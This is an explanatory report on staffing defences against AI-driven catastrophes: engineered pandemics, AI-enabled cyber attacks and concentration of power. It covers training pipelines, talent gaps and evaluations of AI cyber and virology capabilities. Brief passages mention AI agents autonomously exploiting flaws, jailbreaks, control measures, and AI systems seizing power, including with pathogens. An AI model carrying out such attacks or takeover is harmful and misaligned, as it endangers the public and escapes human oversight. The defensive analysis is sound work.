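# Building a workforce to defend against AI-driven catastrophic risks: skills, training pipelines and talent gaps

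## The three threats, the defence they call for, and what a talent gap is

Building a workforce against AI-driven catastrophic risks means recruiting, training and employing people who can prevent disasters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes more likely, or limit the damage when prevention fails. The work draws on occupations as varied as virology, network engineering and treaty negotiation. Some organisations in the field argue that people are its scarcest resource. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses in AI safety and biosecurity (measures against the deliberate or accidental spread of dangerous organisms), writes in *About us* that too few people are working to make AI go well. Whether that is right depends on the type of disaster and on what "too few" means.

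### Three threats

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that someone has altered or built, usually to make it spread more easily or kill more of those it infects. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* describes the worst version as a disease so lethal and contagious that it infects most essential workers despite the precautions now available to them. If too many of them die or refuse to work, supplies of food, water and power stop, and society collapses.

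AI could help people obtain such a pathogen by assisting with planning, technical reading and failed experiments. It is unclear how much it already does so. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design whole viral genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, as the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins, which Kaelber (2026) discusses in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The cases show that some people seek such help, but they reveal little about what those people could have made. There is no public evidence that an AI agent, a system that carries out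 a chain of steps without a person directing each one, has started a bioweapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. AI models also failed to help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This is only partly reassuring, because newer models may give better advice.

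An AI-enabled cyber attack is an intrusion into computer systems in which AI does some or all of the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and moving through the network. It could be catastrophic when the target is critical infrastructure such as water, power or hospitals. Such attacks used to be slow. The Triton malware took two years, according to *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* (Ang, 2025). AI changes the speed of attacks and the skill they require more than it changes their methods. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents involving AI-agent attack tools, and said that attackers' techniques stay the same while their speed and scale grow, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The FBI warned that one such tool lets people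 with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

In October 2025 Ang wrote that no current model could run an operation from reconnaissance to attack by itself. That claim is now partly out of date. Kumari reported in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google had found a system that compared software before and after a security patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and could launch it without human involvement. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

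The damage so far is modest. During a wave of attacks on US water systems in 2026, hackers altered the water pressure in some towns and officials told residents to boil their water, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that a grid attack causing $100 billion in losses would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any grid attack on record. In its analysis, attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate strikes on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by any single technical step. It judges a $10 billion grid attack easier. Outside the grid, the NotPetya malware caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to Ang, years before the current AI tools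 existed. The evidence is therefore good for cheaper and more frequent attacks, but much weaker for the collapse of a country's power supply.

Concentration of power means that a small group, or AI systems themselves, gain control over a state or economy that others can no longer check. This can be a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Bales (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship, along with human extinction, among the events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people's work. A coup needs soldiers who obey, mass surveillance needs clerks and informers, and a firm needs staff who might strike or leave. If AI did that work, nobody could refuse to do it. The notes to Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), a podcast interview, give the example of a "supercharged"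 surveillance state. The case for this threat rests more on argument than the cases for the other two, and people who accept the argument can still disagree about where strong government ends and unchecked government begins.

Defences against the three threats can also conflict. BlueDot interviewed more than 50 experts for its 2025 plan. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over the training and use of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power leaned towards decentralising training and hardening society against misuse. An official who licenses AI training is a defender on the first view but possibly part of the danger on the second, so a list of the jobs that defence requires cannot be politically neutral.

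### Where the idea of a defensive workforce comes from

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. BlueDot Impact recalls that ideas about the risks were then scattered across the internet, and that there were no courses or career paths. When it became an organisation in 2022, its founding announcement focused mainly on education, with courses as the way to get more people working on pressing problems in an informed way. By 2024 its language had shifted, and it wrote that the world needed a "significantly more capable and well-resourced workforce" and that thousands of interested people lacked the support, skills or self-belief to join it. Its mission is now "to build the workforce that protects humanity", according to its *About this blog*.

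BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. Because it raises money to train people, it has an interest in concluding that there is a shortage of trained people. This doesn't justify dismissing the claim, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

Li-Lian Ang, BlueDot's first hire, discussed the idea in April 2026 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants and presses governments to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. The institute says the episode, *Defense in Depth* (2026), covered engineered pandemics, AI-enabled cyber attacks, job loss and disempowerment, and the concentration of power in firms or AI systems. Even BlueDot has no settled list of threats. In 2025, a discussion on the podcast *Into AI Safety* covered reduced oversight in high-risk settings such as accelerated warfare,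 catastrophic terrorism, and concentration of wealth and power, but did not treat cyber attacks as a separate threat model.

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not let a threat through. Nuclear engineers and airlines used this approach long before AI. BlueDot Impact added the inference that every layer needs staff if nobody knows which one will hold. Its 2025 plan named five layers and listed jobs under each.

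| Layer | Aim | Example measures | Jobs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous AI | Controls on computing power, domestic regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Capability evaluations, interpretability research, model audits | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
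| Constrain | Keep dangerous systems under control | Alignment and control techniques, defences against jailbreaks | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Steer social change and spread prosperity | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

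Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. Capability evaluations test what a system can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. Alignment researchers try to give a system the aims its makers intend, while control engineers build restraints meant to work even if those aims are wrong. Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

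BlueDot calls its scheme only one useful way to sort the work. RAND, writing about biological weapons alone, divides the defence into restricted access to AI tools, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. A planner who started from RAND's layers would hire more people to check laboratory orders and would not hire philosophers. BlueDot's list also doesn't include the number of people each layer needs.

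The argument for layered defence depends largely on the layers failing independently. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if they always fail together, one in ten does. Staffing is an obvious reason they could fail together, because evaluators, auditors and red-teamers come partly from the same small pool, and an employer who hires for one layer may leave another short of staff.

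### Four situations that all go by the name of talent gap

People use "talent gap" for at least four situations: jobs that stay unfilled at the pay offered, staff who lack skills they need, too few people for the size of the threat, and trained people with no jobs to fill. The example of a hypothetical charity shows how they differ.

Northgate tests whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. Its staff budget of £1.2 million covers 20 posts at £60,000 each, but only 16 are filled. The other four, all for software engineers, have been empty for a year because AI companies pay engineers £120,000. Higher pay would fill those posts. Ten of the 16 staff are biologists who know pathogens well but cannot write the code to test an AI model. They need training during working hours, because recruiting more people would not teach them to code.

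Developers release 30 models a year that should be tested, but Northgate could test only eight even if all its posts were filled. This shortfall wouldn't appear in any list of vacancies, because nobody has created the missing posts. Closing it would take a bigger budget or a faster way to test. When Northgate advertises a single junior post, 200 people apply, 40 of whom have already finished a relevant training programme. These trained applicants need employers and supervisors, and another course would only add more people competing for the same jobs.

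All of this can be true at once, and fixing one shortfall can worsen another. Suppose Northgate's director doubles the engineers' pay within the same budget. The £240,000 set aside for four engineers now pays for two. Vacancies drop from four to none, and anyone counting unfilled posts would conclude that the gap had closed. But Northgate would have 18 posts instead of 20, and would test fewer models than it had planned.

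BlueDot Impact mostly uses "talent gap" to mean too few people for the size of the threat. It uses the term this way in its target of 100,000 full-time AI safety workers by 2030 and in its example of stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic, above all reusable respirators for workers in food, water and energy. BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on that problem full-time, and estimated that the stockpiles would cost $1 billion to $20 billion for North America. The example is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on how likely and how severe one thinks such a pandemic is, so people who agree on the headcounts can still disagree about the gap.

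### Pipelines and evidence

A training pipeline is the sequence of courses, projects and fellowships that takes a newcomer to a first job in a field. It usually starts with a reading group or a short introductory course, which is cheap and can admit many people. Next comes a longer course or a project, which gives the newcomer some work that an employer can judge. A fellowship follows. This is a selective, usually paid programme lasting some months, in which the fellow works on a project under a mentor. The last step is the first job, and some of those hired later supervise newcomers themselves. The stage with the fewest places limits how many people can complete the sequence. If 1,000 people finish a course, 50 win fellowships and 20 posts open, training another thousand on the course gives employers more choice but doesn't increase the number they hire. The limit is then the field's absorption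 capacity, which is how many new people it can employ and supervise in a given time. BlueDot instead asks its specialists to identify a gap first, then recruit, train and place people who could fill it. Experienced people often skip the sequence. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's biosecurity strategy, took a doctorate in cancer research and had been in the US government for about six months when the Covid-19 pandemic led her to biosecurity. She later built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models at NIST, the US standards agency.

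Different kinds of evidence about shortages are useful for different questions. Counts of staff and job advertisements show how many people do the work now and how many posts are open, but not how many people the threat requires. Surveys and interviews show what employers find hard to hire for and where job seekers get stuck, if the respondents are typical. Programme records show where graduates went, but not the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what participants would have done without it. Able, motivated people might have found the same jobs anyway. Randomised trials of a course or tool can isolate that effect, but only for the people, tasks and AI models in the trial, and the models change every few months. Case reports trace what followed when a government or company hired, lost or moved staff. They are the best evidence of how a shortage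 causes harm, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

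## Roles and skills for defence against engineered pandemics

Defenders can intervene at each stage of an engineered pandemic. They can keep dangerous materials and the knowledge to use them from attackers, detect an outbreak early, protect people from infection, and keep up with treating the sick while society recovers. Biologists and medical staff do most of this work, but protecting people from infection falls mainly to engineers, manufacturers and the buyers of protective equipment.

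| Step | Occupations | Typical training | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep materials and knowledge from attackers | DNA order screeners, biosafety officers, biologists who test AI models, policy specialists | A biology degree and some months on the job to screen orders; a doctorate of four to six years to write virology tests | DNA synthesis companies, laboratories, AI companies, government institutes, think tanks |
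| Detect an outbreak | Laboratory technicians, bioinformaticians, epidemiologists | Weeks or months to take samples; a master's degree or doctorate to analyse sequences or trace an outbreak | Public health agencies, hospitals, water utilities, sequencing companies |
| Protect people | Mechanical and ventilation engineers, workplace safety specialists, aerosol scientists, production and logistics managers | An engineering degree and several years of practice | Equipment makers, building firms, stockpile agencies, nonprofits |
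| Treat and recover | Doctors, nurses, immunologists, clinical trial managers, vaccine production engineers | Two to four years for a nurse; in the US, about nine years after a first degree for an infectious-disease doctor | Hospitals, drug companies, regulators, public health agencies |

A student who starts medical school today will not be an infectious-disease specialist until the mid-2030s. If AI raises the risk of engineered pandemics within the next few years, most new defenders will have to be people who already have a profession and learn its biosecurity applications on the job.

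### Keeping materials and knowledge from attackers

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from companies rather than make them, and screening those orders is one of the few chances to stop a dangerous project before it reaches a laboratory. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and a biologist reviews the orders it flags. Many are harmless, since vaccine researchers also order pieces of dangerous viruses, so the biologist has to know what the piece does and why a laboratory might want it. A colleague, whose job is closer to a bank compliance officer's than a biologist's, checks that the customer exists and has a legitimate use for the order.

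AI has made the biologist's work harder. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that AI design tools can alter a known toxin enough to get past standard screening. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the US make screening mandatory and base it on what a sequence does. Screening by function would probably require rarer skills, because judging what an unfamiliar sequence does is harder than checking it against a list.

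The number of screeners the industry employs depends heavily on the law. US screening rules do not bind the whole private market, as the Belfer Center points out, and companies outside the rules need not employ any screeners. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter for organisations working on global catastrophic biological risks. If Congress made screening mandatory, employers would need more screeners, and a shortage could appear where no vacancies exist now. Customer checks are also spreading to AI. BioTrust, a new company that helps AI developers decide whom to trust with their most capable models, was hiring engineers and someone to lead credential checks.

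In laboratories, biosafety officers decide what containment an experiment requires, train the staff and inspect the rooms. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want safety rules, in proportion to the risk, for all laboratories, including cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. An inspector of a cloud laboratory would have to understand the software as well as the safety cabinets.

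### Biologists who write and grade AI tests

AI companies and governments want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and software engineers need biologists to help answer that. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, virologists wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong, often with a picture of the dish and an account of what the researcher had done. The questions then went through several rounds of review. Each question typically lists about ten explanations, of which one to five are right, and a candidate has to find all the right ones to get the mark.

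The organisers also gave the test to virologists to see how hard it was for people. Each virologist answered only questions from areas in which they claimed expertise, but they still scored just 22%. According to Moulange, the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45% and teams of experts about 40%. The test covers a kind of troubleshooting knowledge, and many experts had expected the lack of it to hold attackers back for years. It does not measure whether someone can handle a pipette, or whether a model could coach a beginner through weeks of physical work.

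A multiple-choice test needs a biologist's judgment only to write the questions, because a computer can mark the answers. Open-ended tests take more work. If an AI model writes a plan for an experiment, a biologist has to decide whether it would work, and whether a mistake is trivial or would ruin the result. Only someone who has done similar experiments can judge this reliably. As models improve, fewer people can write questions the models fail, so the work calls for increasingly senior biologists.

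Moulange thinks developers have put too much effort into testing whether AI helps novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful as test subjects. He expects AI to help people with some expertise the most. Testing that would require biologists with doctorates as both subjects and examiners, all drawn from the same small pool.

The employers he recommends include SecureBio, RAND, the AI companies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems. He also names its smaller US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He puts the most stress on a security mindset, by which he means the ability to see how someone might abuse a system, to understand what different attackers want and can do, and to keep dangerous details private. He says the field especially needs people with long experience in national security or intelligence,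 which people don't get in a biology department.

Few people combine virology with programming, so employers put the two together in one team. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI group tripled its headcount in 2025, adding people in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. This growth suggests that a well-known employer can find evaluators, but it gives little indication of how long the searches took or whether other organisations lost staff to SecureBio.

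### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors and hospital laboratories detect most outbreaks by noticing and reporting patients with an unusual illness. This works only after people have fallen ill, and only if the doctor thinks to ask for the right test. Wastewater can give an earlier sign because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one.

An engineered pathogen may not match any existing test, so planners want metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. A worker at a treatment plant collects a sewage sample. A technician extracts the genetic material and runs the sequencing machine, and a bioinformatician sorts millions of fragments into those that belong to known organisms and those that don't. An epidemiologist then decides whether an unfamiliar signal is a threat or a harmless, uncatalogued microbe. The bioinformatician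 and epidemiologist jobs are the hardest to fill quickly. In July 2026 the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity was asking for proposals on computational detection, sample processing and modelling, so parts of the method are still at the research stage.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a nationwide monitoring system built on long-term contracts with laboratories and sequencing companies, and a multi-year fund with matching grants for state and local governments. The fund matters for staffing as well as finance, because a laboratory cannot keep a bioinformatician on money that arrives only after an outbreak has begun. They also call for specialists who can tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. These specialists would look for traces of engineering in a genome and compare them with what intelligence agencies and the police know.

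### Protecting people from infection

Most of the equipment in this step works against any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified. Respirators filter the air a person breathes. Ventilation and filters clean the air in a room. Far-ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength than the light from ordinary germicidal lamps, can inactivate airborne microbes while people are present. Blueprint Biosecurity is also studying glycol vapours, which disinfect air.

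Physical defences against engineered pandemics require mechanical engineers to design masks, aerosol scientists to measure how many particles get through them, and ventilation engineers to fit equipment into real buildings. Toxicologists have to check that people can safely be exposed for years to the light or vapour used to disinfect air. Workplace safety specialists teach people to wear a respirator so that it seals against the face. None of these people needs to know how to grow a virus, which makes the work safer to advertise and teach.

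BlueDot's argument for stockpiling reusable respirators is an example of how planners can work from a threat to the kind of recruit they need. In late 2025, BlueDot imagined an attack with several pathogens at once, each about as contagious as the Covid-19 virus and fatal to one in five of those infected. Governments would order people to stay at home, which works only while food, water and energy reach them. If the workers who supply these expected to infect and kill their families, many would refuse to go in and the lockdown would fail. BlueDot guessed that 30% or more of the population might then die, but did not estimate how likely the scenario was. The same reasoning applies to milder pandemics, although fewer workers would stay at home and the case for spending billions on respirators would be weaker.

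The US has about 50 million essential workers, and in 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. At one mask per worker per day, the stockpile would run out in less than eleven days. BlueDot estimated that stocks would last 10 to 20 days for healthcare workers alone, with no stockpile for workers in other industries. It preferred elastomeric half-mask respirators, which have a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters. These protect better than N95s and cost less over several months of use, and each filter lasts six to twelve months.

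A rough check suggests that the lower part of BlueDot's cost range for North America, $1 billion to $20 billion, is realistic for the masks alone. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the US government first buy 200,000 reusable respirators, enough for one in 250 essential workers, for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, buying one for every essential worker in the US would cost $2.5 billion. Spare filters, storage, delivery and training would cost extra.

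BlueDot counted fewer than ten people working full-time on preparing stockpiles for a catastrophic pandemic. They included one or two at a company called Protective Equipment, two at Blueprint Biosecurity and two or three at the engineering firm Amodo Design. BlueDot also listed the Center for Health Security, without giving a number. Relevant expertise exists at manufacturers such as 3M, which has a whole division for personal safety equipment, but very little of it goes into preparing for such a pandemic.

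BlueDot looked for founders with experience in design, engineering and manufacturing rather than biology. Biologists had already explained why respirators were necessary, and the remaining work was to design one that fits many different faces, make it cheaply in large numbers and distribute it quickly once a pandemic starts. The preprint *Innovating Respirators* similarly concluded that prototypes existed but nothing on sale combined high protection, comfort, low cost and a universal fit. Respirators have changed little since the mid-1990s, according to the Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*. BlueDot wanted people who had already built a successful company, because it considered past success the best predictor of future success, and it began recruiting them through a small startup programme.

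A founder also needs a customer, and finding one may be harder. BlueDot suggested the national stockpile, donors, or companies that might pay for a kind of pandemic insurance, but had not settled on any of them. Earlier buyers have a poor record. A 3M executive told a National Academies workshop that when demand rose in early 2020, many organisations had no stock and some masks in the US national stockpile were past their shelf life.

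BlueDot's later brief, *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*, instead calls for a policy entrepreneur who will spend two to three years persuading one country's government to pay for a national stockpile. The stockpile should be large enough to protect critical workers through six months of a worst-case pandemic, and be rotated regularly so that the masks don't expire. The brief also accepts one high-quality model of N95, whereas the earlier plan considered N95s inadequate for the scenario. If existing masks are good enough, the field needs people who can secure government funding more than it needs inventors. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, came to a similar conclusion when it made two grants for policy advocacy on better protective equipment.

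No newer count of the field has been published, but it is probably a little larger now. In July 2026 Blueprint Biosecurity was hiring programme officers for respiratory protection, and two or three of them would make a noticeable difference to a field of fewer than ten people. Hiring them would not produce a stockpile unless a government agreed to buy one.

### Treatment, recovery and standing teams

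Treatment employs far more people than the other steps, most of them in ordinary healthcare. Immunologists and chemists develop vaccines and drugs, trial managers recruit patients and track results, and production engineers scale up manufacturing from laboratory batches to millions of doses. Some of this work can start before an outbreak. Moulange reports that vaccines against whole families of viruses, including influenzas and coronaviruses, are in the later stages of human trials. Recovery also depends on nurses, lorry drivers and local officials whom the public trusts.

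Organisations that are ready to start work are often scarce in an emergency. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to keep the staff and contracts for clinical trials permanently in place, so that trials can start without months of negotiation. They also propose signing up private companies in advance to lend laboratories, computers and factories during a crisis, much as US airlines commit aircraft to the military.

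Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' most specific request for staff is for Bio Emergency Services Teams, modelled on the US Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists have responded to nuclear incidents for five decades. A biological team would travel to the site with diagnostic equipment, identify the agent with help from AI, and consult experts elsewhere. Its members would need field epidemiology and laboratory skills, and practice in working with the police and the military. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already has a rapid response team, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it mainly provides extra help to countries with public health outbreaks. The new teams would have their own permanent staff and would also respond to accidents and attacks. Without new legislation, they would have no clear chain of command and no duty to stay ready. There is also no dedicated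 funding to keep them ready between emergencies.

The report also recommends two other groups of government staff. One is a biosecurity team at the US Department of Health and Human Services to coordinate work across government. The other is a group of experts with security clearances to test AI models for biological risks, either in one central body or on loan from their agencies to work side by side. The clearance requirement limits recruitment, since a skilled virologist may be a foreign citizen or unwilling to wait months for approval. The main recommendations specify teams and functions but not staff numbers, so a university can't use them to decide how many virologists to train.

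Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also call for long-term investment in research and talent, and say that cuts to science funding and agency staff are already weakening American biotechnology. A separate proposal to Congress would have the federal personnel office train staff across agencies in biotechnology. This training would help with regulation and procurement, but its main aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, and officials who understand biomanufacturing may still know little about outbreaks.

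### Who is hard to hire

There seems to be no published survey of which roles biosecurity organisations struggle to fill, so the evidence consists of vacancy lists and the views of people in the field. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* lists 15 kinds of post at ten employers, plus a contractor pool at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Five are in operations or administration, including a chief operating officer and an executive assistant. The rest include engineers, programme officers, researchers who study buildings and a specialist in AI and biosecurity. Only a few posts plainly call for a laboratory biologist. The list comes from organisations that chose to send in news, and leaves out most hospitals, drug companies and government agencies.

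A vacancy also doesn't show that a post is hard to fill. In *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience offered £70,000 to £90,000 for a manager or senior manager. By July the same unit had hired a senior policy manager, an associate director and a senior adviser. If the senior policy manager was hired through that advertisement, the search took at most about six months.

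People who recruit for the field describe a shortage. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, and says the main constraint is a lack of people. ("Agentic" here means able to start and finish things without being told to.) It does not say who made the estimate, which must exclude most of the world's public health workers. It asks mostly for non-biological skills: government or national security experience, logistics, operations, and the ability to found an organisation. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports the same shortage from conversations with people in the field, who had a plan and funding but lacked entrepreneurial people who could take over a large project and run it by themselves.

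Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of this work. Its biosecurity programme had spent hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025 and hoped to spend hundreds of millions more, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The programme concentrates on protective equipment, cleaner and better-sealed buildings, early detection, and rapid medical treatments. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, writing for the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training, says she thinks biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety. She found few training programmes devoted to biosecurity and little teaching material on those four defences, and she suggests starting programmes in cities with many biologists or physical engineers. She gives a funder's judgment about where more people would help, but does not list jobs that her colleagues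 have failed to fill.

Together, these accounts make a shortage of project leaders plausible, but they are not independent, because funders, recruiters and organisations in this small field talk to one another and often share grants. Some potential leaders are also already looking for projects, though people who have led one before are harder to find. *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database* (Lin BL, 2026) introduced a database in February 2026 of people who want to lead biosecurity projects or start organisations. For junior recruits, the main limit may instead be mentors' time. *If you're agentic* draws on experience of helping to launch several mentored research programmes, and reports that mentors' time restricted them most.

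### Should generalists move from AI to biosecurity?

Generalists, who run projects and organisations and do not specialise in research, can choose between fields. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2 October 2025), Ajeya Cotra argued that a number of them should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She also counted good writers and analysts as generalists. She was writing for effective altruists, who try to direct their money and careers to where they do the most good, and was then a colleague of the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme.

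Cotra put the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. But fewer people worked on biology, and the field offered many straightforward tasks, such as stockpiling equipment and detecting pathogens, that could remove a large part of the risk. She thought moving from AI to biology would suit people with a background in engineering or physics, and those who found it hard to tell whether their work on AI did any good. Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, supported her advice, although both admitted they had not thought deeply about the subject.

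Cotra's figures put the risk from AI at between 7 and 30 times the risk from engineered pandemics. BlueDot counted about 2,000 people working full-time on AI safety in late 2025, roughly 12 times the estimate of 160 for biosecurity. If the value of adding one more person falls in proportion to the number already in the field, the two ratios roughly cancel. Her case then depends on whether biosecurity tasks are easier to complete, and on the skills of the person moving. The respirator example only partly supports her claim that the tasks are easier, because the engineering is manageable but nobody has yet persuaded a government to pay for it.

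Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, replied the next day that comparing the two risks left out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing coups and making a good future better. Cotra answered that people who were motivated by those reasons and suited to the work had a much stronger case for staying in AI than most. Most generalists she had in mind worked on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she thought comparable with biosecurity. Her 1–3% figure covered people using AI to make pathogens, but not an AI using pathogens to seize power. Pandemic defences would also help in that second case, so her comparison somewhat understated their value.

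The philosopher David Thorstad objected that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, and that the dangers people described to him were not very plausible. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme, offered the example of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. Nobody has made one, and Moulange reports estimates that it is at least ten years away. Cotra had also largely taken her estimate of biological risk from Snyder-Beattie, whose own programme needed recruits. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the comparison with AI, which depends on that estimate. It weakens the case for pandemic defence much less, since Covid-19 killed at least seven million people without threatening humanity's survival.

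## Roles and skills for defence against AI-enabled cyber attacks

Software defences age much faster than a respirator, which can sit in a warehouse for years and still work. Researchers keep finding flaws in programs that people had considered safe, and for each flaw somebody has to write a correction, called a patch, and install it on every computer that runs the program. Attackers try to break in first with an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Much of the work in cyber defence comes from this race.

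### How far AI has changed the threat

AISI has published some of the most detailed measurements of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

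One attacker could run many copies of such a model at once, which would ease the coordination problem that GovAI saw as the main limit on grid attacks. But AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because the model started with access, nobody was watching for it, and it could set off alarms without consequence. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation.

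Newer models are stronger, but there is still some evidence that good defences work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned in August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's own scale, and its *Path to Astra* placed the model there in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that Astra consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but never succeeded against fully hardened ones. Much of the work of hardening a system is routine, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping logs. The results therefore support hiring people to do that work more than they support hiring elite hackers.

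AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate at which the length would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet tell whether these models mark a faster trend or a single jump, partly because they complete nearly all of its longest tasks.

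Companies restrict access to their most capable models, but other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Open-weight developers may take longer to match the recent jump by Mythos Preview, but AISI says it cannot predict this from its comparison. If the gap holds, defenders have less than a year to prepare for each new level of capability, so people who already work in security will have to do most of the preparation.

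### One flaw from discovery to recovery

Suppose an open-source library for unpacking compressed files has a flaw that lets a malicious file take over the computer that opens it. Thousands of products include the library, including the system a hospital uses to receive scans from other clinics.

A vulnerability researcher might find the flaw by reading the code, or by feeding the library millions of malformed files and studying the crashes. The job requires programming skills and detailed knowledge of how computers manage memory. AI now does much of the searching. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month of the project's launch. People still choose which software to search and have to confirm what the model finds.

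The researcher reports the flaw to the library's maintainer, the programmer who looks after its code, often as a volunteer. At a large software company, the report would go to a product security engineer. Either one reproduces the fault, checks whether an attacker could reach it in normal use, and decides how urgent it is. AI can make a first estimate of severity, but not reliably. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings in open-source software as high or critical, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026). After checking a sample, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of them to deserve that rating, according to *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026). On that estimate, more than a third of the model's serious warnings would be false or less serious than rated.

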